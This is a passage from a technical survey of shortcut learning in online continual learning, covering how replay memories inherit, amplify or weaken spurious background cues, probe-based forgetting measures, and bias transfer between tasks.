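All these measures require someone to suspect the right attribute first. CIFAR-10 has no background labels, so researchers would have to label or edit the images before they could use these measures to test whether the sky in Wei and colleagues' heatmaps is a shortcut.

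### Images whose loss stays high

The training loss can reveal exceptions to a shortcut without attribute labels. In the running example, where 5% of images are exceptions, a network that uses only the background gives a 95% probability to the class that usually appears with that background. Its loss is $-\log 0.95 = 0.05$ on an airplane in the sky and $-\log 0.05 = 3.0$ on a parked airplane. A learner could use this difference to detect the shortcut and to decide which images to store.

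The gap is harder to interpret when the data arrive in a stream. When a task begins, all its images have a high loss because the classes are new, so the gap appears only after the network has learned the shortcut. It can then disappear for stored images, because replay repeats them so often that the network may memorise the exceptions. Forgetting also raises the loss on old classes, whatever their backgrounds. New images later in the task give the most reliable measurement, provided their loss is measured just before the network first trains on them.

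A high loss can have other causes, such as a wrong label or a blurred picture. Suppose a task has 10,000 images, of which 500 are exceptions to the shortcut and 200 have wrong labels. Even if these had the 700 highest losses, 29% of them would be mislabelled. Someone would still have to look through them to find the exceptions and work out what they have in common. If every airplane in the task is in the sky and every cat is on grass, there are no exceptions, so the loss can't reveal the shortcut.

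### Does forgetting come from the features or the output layer?

A network that relies on shortcuts can still forget old classes for another reason. Its earlier layers compute features, and its output layer turns these into class scores. If the output layer scores the old classes incorrectly, accuracy on them collapses even if the features still separate them.

To tell these failures apart, researchers use a linear probe. They freeze the network, discard its output layer and train a new linear classifier on the features, using labelled images of the old classes. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) measures forgetting in the features by how much the probe's accuracy drops after the network has learned a new task. With $a_{i,j}$ as the network's own accuracy, as before, and $a^*_{i,j}$ as the probe's, the two kinds of forgetting are

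$$F^{\text{output}}_{i,j} = a_{j,j} - a_{i,j}, \qquad F^{\text{features}}_{i,j} = a^*_{j,j} - a^*_{i,j}.$$

In *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) measured forgetting in both the features and the output layer while varying the size of the replay memory. A small memory was enough to keep old classes separable in the features, but the output layer needed a far larger one. The gap between output and feature forgetting closed only when the memory held nearly all the old data. In one variant, they split CIFAR-100 into four tasks, reduced the features to ten dimensions and stored 5% of the data from each old task. Output forgetting was 52 points and feature forgetting 26 with one classifier over all classes, compared with 18 and 15 with a separate output head for each task.

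Their explanation starts from neural collapse, in which a network trained for long enough maps all training images of a class to nearly the same point. If only a few images of an old class remain in the memory, many different boundaries perfectly separate their points from those of other classes. Nothing in the training data favours a boundary that would also correctly classify the old images outside the memory.

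They also proved that replay preserves some separation between old classes. They measure the separation of classes 1 and 2 by the distance between their average features $\mu$ relative to the spread $\Sigma$ around those averages:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2)}.$$

In their model, the features of an old class are a mixture. A share $\pi$, which grows with the memory, behaves like the features of classes still in training, and the rest behaves like those of classes the network never learned. After long training, the separation settles at a level proportional to $\pi^2/(1-\pi)^2$. This ratio is above zero however small the memory, but it is only 0.012 when $\pi$ is 0.1, compared with 1 when $\pi$ is 0.5.

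The theory assumes training until the loss reaches zero, and the experiments on CIFAR-100 with an untrained network used 200 epochs for the first task. An online learner trains far less than that, but Soutif–Cormerais and colleagues found a similar gap in the online class-incremental setting. On CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks, with 2,000 stored images and three training steps per batch, ER scored 28.2% with its own output layer, while a probe on its features scored 44.9%. A network trained on the same images in shuffled order scored 35.3% with its output layer and 45.8% with a probe. Splitting the stream into tasks therefore lowered accuracy by 7.1 points at the output layer but only 0.9 points with the probe.

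This result weighs against the idea that training on a few classes at a time ruins the features, at least with replay. Half of every training batch came from the memory, so ER rarely trained on the current classes alone. A-GEM, which uses the memory only to restrict its updates, had a probe accuracy of just 18.7%. The result is less informative about the effect of a single pass, because the network trained on shuffled images also made only one pass through them. If a single pass produces overly simple features, both networks would have had them.

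Probes can also make features look better than they are. A probe trains on all the classes together, so it can use a faint wing feature that the network's output layer did not use. Its test images are ordinary photographs, in which the sky is still a useful cue. High probe accuracy shows that the features separate the classes, but they may do so partly through backgrounds. Neither Soutif–Cormerais and colleagues nor Lanzillotta and colleagues report testing their probes on images with altered backgrounds.

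Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations*, reached the opposite conclusion about features. Their method, RanDumb, passes the pixels through a random transformation, fixed before any data arrive, instead of learning features. It then assigns each image to the class whose average features are nearest, after adjusting for how the features vary together. On Split CIFAR-10, RanDumb scored 55.6% without storing any images, compared with 19.4% for ER and 57.8% for OnPro, both with 100 stored images.

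RanDumb changes the classifier as well as the features, though. Its class averages do not depend on the order in which the images arrive, so it cannot develop a recency bias. On CIFAR-100 it scored 28.6%, about the same as Soutif–Cormerais and colleagues' ER, but a probe trained on ER's features scored 44.9%. The training set-ups differed, and the probe could use all the training data at once. Even so, the comparison suggests that ER had learned better features than random ones but that its output layer used them poorly.

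Features can also fall short without any forgetting. Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, randomly divided CIFAR-100 and a 100-class ImageNet subset into four chunks that all contained the same classes. They trained a network on one chunk after another for many epochs and saved a copy after each chunk. A probe on the combined features of all the copies had access to everything the network had learned, yet it did worse than a probe on a network that kept training on all the data so far. On the ImageNet subset, replaying 3% of the old images did not consistently match the combined copies, but replaying 15% did, and replaying 30% closed about half of the remaining gap to the network trained on all the data.

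Hess and colleagues attribute the gap to simplicity bias. A network that sees one chunk of data at a time can learn shortcuts that work on that chunk instead of better features, and it will lack those features even if it forgets nothing. In their experiment with handwritten digits, the network first learned to separate odd from even digits in clean images, then small from large digits in noisy ones. Features from joint training separated odd from even digits in noisy images better than the combined features from separate training.

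The digit experiment shows that learning tasks together can produce more widely useful features, but neither experiment identifies a shortcut. In the chunk experiments, each saved network had trained for about 100 epochs on a quarter of the images, so overfitting could explain some of the gap. Hess and colleagues' result does show that the measure of feature forgetting misses features the network never learned. For example, a network that had only ever detected backgrounds could show no feature forgetting.

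Wei and colleagues' claim that shortcut learning is "the key limiting factor" in online continual learning is too strong, since replacing the output layer can recover much of the lost accuracy. But shortcuts can cause errors in that layer. In Kim and colleagues' argument about forgetting, the network still detects the sky, but the sky now adds to the score for birds. A new output layer trained on airplanes and birds together could correct this without changing the features.

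Recency bias and shortcuts should produce different patterns of errors. Recency bias alone would make a model mislabel old images as any of the newest classes, whereas a sky shortcut would make it mislabel airplanes as classes that share their background. Wei and colleagues' results for OCM, the second-best method in their comparison, show signs of both. At the end of the stream, when ships and trucks were the newest classes, OCM labelled 36.5% of the airplanes as ships and 12.7% as trucks. It labelled 10.9% of the automobiles as ships and 29.9% as trucks. Nearly half of the airplanes were assigned to the newest classes, but which of the two OCM chose depended partly on similarity. Blue backgrounds could explain why it mistook airplanes for ships, but automobiles and trucks also look alike as objects, which could explain why it confused them.

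Backgrounds do not seem to be the main cause of forgetting on ImageNet-9. ER's forgetting was 55.8 points on the original photographs. When Kim and colleagues edited the images to isolate the objects, it was still 45.0 points, even though ER had less accuracy to lose on those images.

### A classifier that never looks at the image

Some measures reward a shortcut that is not in the images. Online accuracy, for example, tests a model on the next images in the stream just before it trains on them, and averages the results over time. In *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues showed that a "blind" classifier can do well on this measure without seeing any images, by predicting the most common of the last few labels.

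The test used two streams of photos in chronological order. CGLM contains 460,000 photos of 10,788 landmarks, and CLOC contains 39 million photos that a model must assign to one of about 700 places. People often upload several photos of the same place in a row, so the next label tends to repeat the last one. Copying the last label gave 50% online accuracy on CGLM, where random guessing gives 0.01%. On CLOC, using the last ten labels gave 17%, against a random baseline of 2%.

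Networks can exploit the same pattern. Hammoud and colleagues built one called OverAdapt, which keeps its pretrained features fixed and trains only the output layer, always on the most recent images. It reached 82% online accuracy on CGLM and 27% on CLOC, but the final model scored 5% and 1% on held-out images from the whole stream.

They propose near-future accuracy instead, which tests the model on an image $S$ places further ahead. With $f_t$ as the model after step $t$, the score at that step is

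$$a_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f_t(x_{t+1+S}) = y_{t+1+S} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and setting $S=0$ gives ordinary online accuracy. They choose the smallest $S$ at which the blind classifier does no better than chance, so that the test images stay as close as possible to the current data. This was 256 images for CGLM and 16,384 for CLOC. On CGLM, OverAdapt's accuracy then fell by about 70 points, while networks that trained on a random sample of all past images scored about the same as before and overtook it.

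The correction does not work for a stream split into tasks. Only two classes arrive during each task of Split CIFAR-10, so repeating the last label would give about 50% online accuracy. To remove the correlation between recent labels and the test label, $S$ would have to extend beyond the task's 10,000 images, but the test images would then belong to classes that the model had never seen. Measuring accuracy over all ten classes at the end of the stream avoids the problem, because a blind classifier scores only 10%.

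## How can a replay memory inherit and amplify a shortcut?

In the first task of the running example, 95% of the airplanes have sky behind them. If the memory is filled by reservoir sampling, then on average 95% of its stored airplanes will also have sky behind them. The memory thus inherits the stream's correlation, and replay repeats it in later tasks. Amplification is the stronger claim that replay makes the model rely on the sky more than training on the stream alone would.

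To measure amplification, researchers could compare the replay learner with a network that trains on every image of the stream, old and new together. Both would train on the same correlation, so any extra reliance on the sky would have to come from the memory. A network with no memory would be a poor comparison because it forgets the old classes so completely that there is little left to measure.

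Reservoir sampling does not favour images of airplanes in the sky, so something else must amplify the shortcut. Possible causes could include chance imbalances in a small memory, constant repetition of stored images, non-random selection rules, saved model outputs, and artificial images that replace old ones.

### Small memories lose the exceptions

In *Towards Unbiased Continual Learning*, Capitani, Bonicelli and colleagues argue that a small random memory will mostly hold images that follow the correlation, and that replaying them compounds the bias. Their main experiments use eight tasks with celebrity photographs. In each task, the model predicts whether a face has an attribute such as eyeglasses or a necklace, and in 95% of the training images the answer matches the person's gender. The memory holds 256, 512 or 1,024 images.

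Eight yes-or-no tasks make 16 classes. If the classes share the memory slots equally and 5% of the images break the correlation, the chance that a class's $n$ slots contain none of those images is $0.95^n$.

| Memory size | Slots per class | Average exceptions per class | Chance of none | Classes with none, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 16 | 0.8 | 44% | 7.0 |
| 512 | 32 | 1.6 | 19% | 3.1 |
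| 1,024 | 64 | 3.2 | 4% | 0.6 |

With 256 slots, about seven classes have no counterexample in memory once their task is over. A counterexample in either of a task's two classes is enough to contradict the rule that gender predicts the answer. The chance that both classes lack one is 19%, so gender would predict the answer perfectly in the stored examples of one or two of the eight tasks.

A memory that has the right share of exceptions on average can still increase the model's reliance on the shortcut, because a shortage of exceptions strengthens the shortcut more than an equal excess weakens it. In the simple model of gradient starvation above, the background feature stops growing at a margin of 2.9 when 5% of the images are exceptions. Doubling the share to 10% lowers that margin only to 2.2, but with no exceptions the feature can grow without limit.

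This argument is sound but limited, and Capitani and colleagues' results do not show that the effect is large. The table gives worst-group accuracy with 1,024 stored images, averaged over the tasks. The third dataset contains tissue images, split into four tasks, in which the presence of a tumour is linked to the hospital that supplied the image. CFIX is designed to counter spurious correlations by giving more weight to groups it finds by clustering.

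| Method | Faces, first set | Faces, second set | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 14.9% | 8.1% | 48.5% |
| ER-ACE (replay) | 16.4% | 13.1% | 56.8% |
| DER++ (replay with saved outputs) | 21.8% | 18.0% | 53.4% |
| CFIX, no replay | 18.0% | 17.7% | 59.6% |
| CFIX with random replay | 17.8% | 19.8% | 55.9% |

Replay alone never scored below training without replay. The result closest to measured harm was a 3.7-point drop when a random memory was added to CFIX on the tissue images, but the same change helped on the second set of faces. All the face scores are very low, which is consistent with the memory inheriting the shortcut, since even joint training on all the data lost worst-group accuracy as the correlation grew stronger. Forgetting also lowers these scores, so the comparison cannot separate its effect from that of bias.

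Increasing the memory from 256 to 1,024 slots cuts the chance that a class has no exceptions in memory from 44% to 4%. Yet when Capitani and colleagues ran their own method with a random memory, the larger size raised worst-group accuracy only from 14.1% to 17.9% on the first set of faces and from 18.7% to 20.5% on the second. A few exceptions per class were evidently not enough. Filling the memory according to loss instead of at random helped much more. The networks were pretrained, trained for 25 epochs per task and had a separate output for each task, so the numbers may not carry over to a single pass.

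Fixed datasets provide clearer evidence. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained pretrained networks on subsets of Waterbirds, a dataset in which 95% of waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of landbirds in front of land. As random subsets got smaller, average accuracy stayed high while worst-group accuracy fell substantially. The number of training steps was the same for every subset size, so a network with a tenth of the images saw each one ten times as often. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of having few images and repeating them often, as in a replay memory, but without the new images that a stream also supplies.

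A small sample can also misrepresent a class in other ways. In *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar (2026) asked why some old classes are forgotten more than others even when each has the same number of stored images. Of their three predictors of forgetting, the best was the difference, at the output layer, between the gradient from a class's stored images and the gradient from its full training data. A sample that lacked exceptions to a shortcut would produce such a difference, but so would any other gap in the sample, and the study did not include a spurious attribute. The study was also not online, because the learner selected images to store at the end of each task, when the task's whole dataset was still available.

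### Repetition and memorised exceptions

On Split CIFAR-10, a learner with 500 slots replays each of them about 128 times per task. With 100 slots, 1,000 steps of 64 replayed images come to

$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 64}{100} = 640$$

replays per slot, while an image that never enters the memory still contributes to only one step. Stored images also make up 64 of the 74 images in each step, or 86%.

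At the end of the first task, such a memory holds about 50 airplanes, two or three of them parked on grass. The model will not see the nearly 250 other parked airplanes again, so those two or three are the only airplanes it can still train on that contradict the background rule.

At first, the exceptions strongly counteract the shortcut, because a network that relies on the background gets them badly wrong. The network can reduce its loss on them by learning the shape of an airplane, which would help with every other airplane, or by learning some peculiarity of each photograph, such as a fuel truck in one corner. Learning peculiarities would be inefficient with hundreds of different exceptions, but it works well when the same three photographs are replayed repeatedly.

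Once the network has memorised an image of a parked airplane to a margin of 4, the update from that image shrinks to about 2% of its maximum. Exceptions like this still make up 5% of the memory, but once memorised, they no longer stop the background feature from growing on the remaining images.

The single pass makes the imbalance worse because an online learner sees only its stored examples more than once. It therefore has the most opportunity to memorise the stored exceptions it depends on.

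This has been argued but not shown for shortcuts in online replay. The strongest support comes from the experiments described earlier, in which large networks memorised the exceptions in a fixed dataset and used the spurious feature for everything else. Those networks trained until they made no errors on the training data. A direct test in a stream would compare the loss on stored exceptions with the loss on exceptions that never entered the memory. If the first fell to zero and the second stayed high, the network would have memorised the stored exceptions.

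Theory supports treating memory size and repetition as separate problems. *Understanding Replay Generalization in Continual Learning* (2026) distinguishes the error caused by compressing the stream into a small memory from the error caused by relying repeatedly on the same stored examples. Earlier analyses had merged the two. If the separation holds for shortcuts, replaying less often would reduce memorisation but would not recover exceptions that were never stored.

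Even an unlimited memory does not rule out memorisation. Ding, Xu and Ji (2026), in *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning*, analysed a small convolutional network that trains on all past data at every task. Each input has one patch with a signal that determines the label and another with random noise. What happens to task $k$ after training up to task $m$ depends mainly on the ratio

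$$\frac{1}{(\tau\sqrt{d})^{3}} \sum_{p \le m} c_{pk}\, s_p^{3},$$

where $s_p$ is the strength of the signal in task $p$, $c_{pk}$ is the overlap between the signals of tasks $p$ and $k$, $\tau$ is the noise level and $d$ is the number of dimensions. If the noise from later tasks outweighs the accumulated signal, the network forgets a task it had learned, despite replaying all of its data. If enough signal accumulates, replay can rescue a task that the network had at first failed to learn. The noise here is unrelated to the label, so the theorem is about memorisation and does not cover a spurious cue that competes with the signal.

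### Which images a selection rule keeps

Selection rules that are not random can change the share of exceptions directly. Dharmasiri and colleagues measured this with a "bias level", the largest value over all classes $y$ and attributes $a$ of

$$B(y,a) = \frac{P(a \mid y)}{P(a)}.$$

In the first task of the running example, 95% of airplane images and half of all images contain sky, so the bias level is 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. With two classes of equal size, the maximum is 2, which is reached when one of the backgrounds appears with only one class.

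They ranked images by difficulty and kept the easiest or the hardest. One method, EL2N, ranks images by the size of a trained network's error. Another uses a pretrained network's features to group similar images into clusters, then ranks each image by its distance from the nearest cluster centre. In a dataset of cars with misleading objects beside them, a random tenth of the images had a bias level of 1.92. The level was 2.0 for the tenth with the smallest errors and 1.54 for the tenth with the largest, which means about 23% of the latter were exceptions if both kinds are equally common. Selecting by distance kept the level between 1.92 and 1.93.

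On Waterbirds, selecting examples by distance gave levels between 1.89 and 2.00, compared with 1.87 for a random tenth. Dharmasiri and colleagues call these levels similar, but small differences near the top of the scale reflect larger differences in the selected data. At 2.00, one of the two kinds of exception has practically disappeared.

The effect on the trained network is less regular. The next table shows worst-group accuracy after training on 40% of the images.

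| Dataset | Random | Largest errors | Smallest errors | Closest to a centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 74.6% | 30.2% | 37.1% |
| Cars with misleading objects | 52.0% | 54.0% | 49.6% | 44.0% |
| Metashift (animals, backgrounds) | 73.8% | 78.5% | 58.6% | 56.9% |
| Celebrities (hair colour, gender) | 58.9% | 38.3% | 79.0% | 78.9% |

Keeping easy or typical images hurt the worst group on the first three datasets but helped it a great deal on the celebrity photographs. Difficult images beat a random choice only when the subset was larger than about 10% of the data on Waterbirds and the cars, and larger than 40% on Metashift. A memory of 500 images is 1% of the Split CIFAR-10 stream, which is below both thresholds.

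Part of the reason is that the hardest images include mislabelled and very unusual ones. Dharmasiri and colleagues tested this by fixing the number of images from each combination of class and attribute. Choosing the hardest images within each group worked about as well as choosing random ones, or worse, even though the share of exceptions was the same. The share of exceptions in a memory therefore only partly predicts what the network will learn from it.

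Herding, a common selection rule in class-incremental learning with many epochs, also keeps typical images. It adds images one at a time so that the average of the stored features stays close to the average of the whole class. Suppose that the features of airplanes varied only in the background, with 5% on grass. The first ten picks would all be airplanes in the sky. The eleventh would be an airplane on grass, because adding it would bring the stored average closer to 5%. A herded memory of 16 airplanes would then always contain one exception, whereas a random memory would have none 44% of the time. Real features vary in many other ways, which may determine the picks instead. A rule that simply keeps the images closest to the class average doesn't add exceptions to balance the stored average.

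GSS, one of the online methods in the earlier comparison, stores images whose gradients differ as much as possible. When a network relies on the background, an exception such as a parked airplane has a large gradient that points against those of most other airplanes. GSS should therefore store more exceptions than reservoir sampling does, and probably more mislabelled images as well. GSS lost the least accuracy of the five methods when Kim and colleagues removed the backgrounds, which fits this reasoning, but they did not report the share of exceptions in its memory.

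Kim and colleagues conjecture that ASER's diverse memory weakens shortcuts. They cite the small benefit ASER got from DropTop, their method for countering shortcuts. Averaged over three benchmarks, DropTop raised ASER's accuracy by only 3% in relative terms, compared with 7% for ER. But it raised GSS's accuracy by about 6%, although GSS also aims for a diverse memory. ASER had the lowest accuracy of the five methods on isolated objects.

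The way ASER chooses which images to keep casts further doubt on the conjecture. Shim and colleagues estimate each image's value to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns an image to the class of the most similar stored images. An image's value is positive if it is close to others of its own class and negative if it is close to those of another class. To decide what to keep, ASER uses the cooperative form of this value, which rewards closeness to the same class. If the network's features mostly reflect the background, a parked airplane will have features similar to those of cats and get a low value. ASER might then discard the exceptions that reservoir sampling would have kept.

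### Saved outputs can repeat old mistakes

Some replay methods store the scores the network gave each image and train later versions of the network to reproduce them. This form of distillation can pass on a shortcut even when the shortcut gives the wrong class for the stored image. Suppose that, when an image of a parked airplane was stored, the network relied on the background and scored "cat" 2.9 higher than "airplane". DER, which uses only the saved scores as targets for replayed images, would keep training the network to classify this airplane as a cat.

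DER++ also replays the correct label. Its loss on stored images is

$$\frac{\alpha}{K}\lVert z - q \rVert^2 + \beta\,\mathrm{CE}(z, y),$$

where $z$ are the current scores, $q$ the saved ones, $K$ is the number of classes and CE is the cross-entropy with the correct label $y$. Take ten classes, $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.5$, and consider only the scores for airplane and cat. The two terms balance when "airplane" leads by about 1.1, which corresponds to a probability of 76%. The network now gets the image right, but at that point the image stops pushing against the background rule. With the label alone, it would have gone on pushing.

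Wei and colleagues argue that biased features harm distillation in online learning. In the supplement to *Online Prototype Learning* (2023), they added distillation to ER on Split CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell from 19.4% to 17.0% with 100 stored images, from 20.9% to 17.3% with 200, and from 26.0% to 17.6% with 500, so a larger memory gave almost no benefit when distillation was used.

The cause of the drop is uncertain. The earlier network is inaccurate for many reasons after a single pass, and reproducing its outputs may also make new classes harder to learn. Distillation does not always lower accuracy in this setting. In Kim and colleagues' single-pass experiments, DER++ scored 59.8% on Split CIFAR-10 against 55.4% for ER, though it did slightly worse than ER on two other benchmarks. The two methods were almost equal on isolated objects, so there is no sign that saved outputs made the network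 more dependent on backgrounds.

*What Must Replay Preserve?* (October 2026) shows which parts of the saved scores matter. Deng, Ma and colleagues trained DER++ on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, with 500 stored images and 50 epochs per task. They separated the scores for classes the network had already learned when it stored an image from the scores for classes it learned later. They altered each group and measured the loss of accuracy, before and after correcting for recency bias. The correction adds a single constant to all scores of the newest task.

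| Change to the saved scores | Cost before correction | Cost after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Stop matching the scores of later classes | 14.9 points | 1.8 points |
| Swap the scores of known wrong classes within each task | 4.3 points | 4.0 points |

The scores of later classes carry little information, since replacing them with a constant such as −2 worked about as well as keeping them. They mainly hold down the scores of newer classes on old images. Swapping the scores of known classes did lasting damage even though it preserved every value, so these scores carry useful information about which wrong class came close.

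Saved scores could pass on a shortcut. When the network stores an image of a bird in the second task, it has already learned to classify airplanes, and a high score for "airplane" might reflect the wings or the sky. Deng and colleagues showed that saved scores pass on relations between classes, but they did not test any spurious attribute, so their result does not show whether those relations rest on objects or backgrounds. Methods that save a heatmap with each image carry the same risk, since an old heatmap may highlight the wrong part of the image.

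### Artificial memories create a shortcut of their own

A memory can also contain a cue that was never in the stream if the learner replaces its stored photographs with artificial ones, for example to protect privacy. *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut* (2026) describes such a system. A vision-language model writes captions for the images of each task, including details such as colour, pose and background. Later, an image generator that has not been trained on the stream turns the captions into pictures of the old classes. The setting is class-incremental with one classifier, but the network trains for several epochs per task.

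During training, all images of old classes are synthetic and all real images belong to new classes. The network can therefore tell old classes from new ones by whether an image looks generated. At test time every image is real, so the network assigns images of old classes to the newest task. It can still distinguish the classes within a task when told which task an image belongs to.

The explanation treats the features $z$ of an image as a sum,

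$$z = z_{\text{sem}}(y) + z_{\text{dom}}(d) + \epsilon,$$

where the first part depends on the class $y$, the second on whether the image is real or synthetic, and $\epsilon$ is noise. If the difference between real and synthetic images is much larger than the differences between classes, it dominates the decision.

The remedy, DREAM, also generates synthetic images of the new classes. For these classes the learner has both kinds of image, so it can estimate how real and synthetic features differ:

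1. DREAM subtracts the average real features from real images and the average synthetic features from synthetic ones.
2. For each new class, it finds the main direction in which real images differ from the centre of the synthetic ones.
3. It combines these directions into a shared set of five, $U$, and shrinks the features along them with the projection $P = I - \gamma UU^\top$, where $\gamma = 0.8$.
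4. An additional loss pulls synthetic and real features of a class towards the average of its real features.

This relies on the difference being about the same for old and new classes, which is plausible because one unchanged generator makes all the images. On CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, accuracy averaged over the stages rose from 33.3% without the remedy to 41.0% with the first step, 67.7% with the first three, and 69.7% with all four. Training on all the real data together gave 70.5%.

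The 33.3% baseline used the same data as DREAM, including synthetic images of new classes. Adding these was evidently not enough, probably because every real image still belonged to a new class. Removing the shared directions completely ($\gamma = 1$) lowered accuracy to 56.9%, so they must also contain information about the classes.

The shortcut is a better explanation for most of the loss than recency bias, although both can make a model mistake old images for the newest classes. Removing the difference between real and synthetic images greatly improved accuracy, and a test with mixed generators also supports this explanation. Without DREAM, accuracy was 39.2% when two generators each supplied half of the classes and 33.0% with a single generator, because more varied artefacts are harder to use as a cue. With DREAM, accuracy was slightly lower with two generators (68.1%) than with one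 (69.3%), because a single generator's artefacts are easier to find and remove.

This mechanism has the best experimental support of those here. It could apply to stored images that are heavily compressed or condensed, if they look different enough from fresh ones, but it does not apply to a memory of untouched photographs.

### Replay can also weaken a shortcut

When the second task introduces birds and deer, a learner without a memory can again classify 95% of the images correctly from the background alone. With replay, the same batches also contain images of airplanes from the first task, also against sky.

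Early in the second task, the memory contains only airplanes and cats, so each training step uses about 32 of each from memory, along with five new birds and five new deer. Of the images with sky, 82% are airplanes and 13% are birds. By the end of the task, when the memory holds all four classes equally, 41% are airplanes and 54% are birds. Sky is no longer enough to identify the class at any point in the task. At the end, a network that used only the background would give an airplane in the sky a probability of about 0.41, so the gradient on the correct score would be 0.59, compared with 0.05 when the only classes were airplane and cat. Training on two classes at a time had removed the pressure to find a better feature, and replay restores most of it.

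This helps against the sky as a local spurious feature, but less against the ordinary spurious correlation between airplanes and sky. Even with all four classes present, the background still rules out cats and deer 95% of the time, so a network can first use the sky to rule them out and then use shape to separate airplanes from birds. It would still mistake a parked airplane for a cat or a deer. Only images that break the correlation, such as parked airplanes, contradict the first step, and a small memory has few of them.

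Memorisation also limits the correction. With 100 slots, about 25 airplanes remain after the second task and ten at the end of the stream. The network may learn to recognise those particular airplanes and label other sky pictures as birds. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that a small memory preserves the features much better than the output layer, which suggests that the network could keep a useful shape feature and still make this mistake.

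Some methods choose images for replay in a way that should strengthen the correction. MIR replays the stored images that a trial update harms most. If learning about birds links the sky to "bird", those are images of airplanes in the sky. ASER selects stored images whose features are close to those of new images from other classes, along with images that represent the old classes well. Shim and colleagues designed this second part because MIR tends to pick many similar images from one class.

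Neither method beat ER in Kim and colleagues' test on isolated objects, so the result gives no reason to think that selecting old airplanes to replay beside new birds makes a network rely more on objects. It doesn't disprove the correction either, because ER also replays such images, though its selection is less targeted.

Whether replay corrects or strengthens a shortcut also depends on how the model's outputs are set up. In Ding and colleagues' theory, every task uses the same two labels, +1 and −1. If airplanes and birds were both +1, the sky would be a signal shared by the two tasks, and replaying them together would strengthen the model's reliance on it. In Capitani and colleagues' experiments, each task has a separate output, so the model is never trained to tell airplanes from birds, and replaying stored airplanes does not teach it that the sky appears with both. Online class-incremental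 learning uses a single classifier over all classes, which must distinguish the two, so results from the other settings may overstate how much harm replay does there.

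## Does bias measurably pass from one task to another?

To test whether bias passes between tasks, Lee and colleagues trained a model on the same sequence of tasks twice, once with a strong spurious correlation in one task and once without it. They compared how biased the model was on the other tasks, whose data were unbiased both times. They call any increase in bias on those tasks "bias transfer".

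In the running example, suppose the airplanes and cats follow the 95-to-5 pattern, while birds and deer appear equally often in front of sky and grass. Bias has transferred forward if the network then mistakes birds on grass for deer more often than it would have without the pattern. If the birds and deer follow the pattern instead, bias has transferred backward when changing the background now changes the network's answer for airplanes.

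Lee and colleagues found that bias passes forward to later tasks when a method preserves old knowledge, and backward to earlier tasks when it adapts freely. Their networks trained for many epochs per task, and only some of the experiments used replay.

### Three benchmarks with adjustable bias

Split CIFAR-100S is task-incremental and has a colour bias. It divides CIFAR-100 at random into ten tasks of ten classes. In each task, five classes appear mostly in colour during training and the other five mostly in greyscale. The share of images that follow this pattern ranges from 50% at level 0, which is unbiased, to 99% at level 6. The levels are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so level 2 is about 63% and level 4 about 79%. Every test image comes in both colour and greyscale, as the bias-flipped misclassification rate (BMR) requires.

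CelebA² is domain-incremental. The model decides whether the face in a celebrity photograph is young. Gender is the spurious attribute, and the seven bias levels are the same. People's mouths are closed in one task and slightly open in the other. The measure here is the difference of classwise accuracy (DCA).

Split ImageNet-100C is class-incremental and also has ten tasks of ten classes. Lee and colleagues added random noise to a chosen share of one class's training images and to 1% of the images in the other classes. A network can then learn to associate noise with that class.

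They trained all networks from scratch, for 50 epochs per task on the face benchmark and 70 on the other two, and averaged the results over four runs.

### Matching runs on stability and plasticity

A method that barely learns a new task can't pick up much of its bias, and one that forgets an old task has little of that task's bias left to carry forward. Lee and colleagues therefore compared the biased and unbiased runs at a similar balance between stability (keeping old knowledge) and plasticity (learning new tasks).

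To measure this balance, they combine forgetting $F_T$ with intransigence $I_T$, which is how much worse a method learns each task than plain fine-tuning does. With $a_{j,j}$ as the method's accuracy on task $j$ just after training on it, and $a^{\text{ft}}_{j,j}$ as the same figure for fine-tuning,

$$I_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\big(a^{\text{ft}}_{j,j} - a_{j,j}\big).$$

A high $F_T - I_T$ means the method favours plasticity. Each method has a setting that shifts the balance, such as the memory size in experience replay (ER). Lee and colleagues varied this setting and rescaled $F_T - I_T$ so that each method's most stable version scored 0% and its most plastic version 100%. If a method's values ranged from 0 to 60 points, a version with 15 points would score 25%.

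Because each method has its own scale, a score of 25% for ER and 25% for another method can mean quite different amounts of forgetting. The scale works for comparing biased and unbiased runs of one method, but not for ranking methods by how much bias they transfer.

### Forward transfer

With plain fine-tuning on Split CIFAR-100S, BMR on the unbiased second task was 11.53% when the first task had been strongly biased and 10.72% when it had not. This 0.8-point gap over four runs could be chance. Similar effects have been reported in ordinary transfer learning, where a network trained on one large dataset is adapted to another.

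Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet and trained a network on the altered dataset. They then adapted the network to datasets without squares. Adding a square to a test image turned correct answers into wrong ones more often than it did for a network trained on clean ImageNet. The effect was weaker when they retrained all the layers instead of only the last one. When the new training images also had squares, spread evenly over the classes, retraining all the layers removed the bias, but retraining only the last layer did not.

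A linear classifier shows why a bias can survive. With weights $w$, the gradient from a new example $x_i$ with label $y_i$ is

$$\nabla \ell_w(x_i, y_i) = \big(\sigma(w^\top x_i) - y_i\big)\, x_i,$$

which is a multiple of the example itself. If a direction $v$ is absent from all the new examples, so that $v^\top x_i = 0$ for each of them, then $w^\top v$ never changes. A classifier that had learned to respond to sky would keep that response through a task made up of indoor photographs.

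In an unbiased Split CIFAR-100S task, by contrast, half of each class is in colour and half in greyscale. Any rule based on colour therefore fails on these images, and fine-tuning can change every layer to correct it. Salman and colleagues' results therefore suggest that the forward effect should be small, as Lee and colleagues found.

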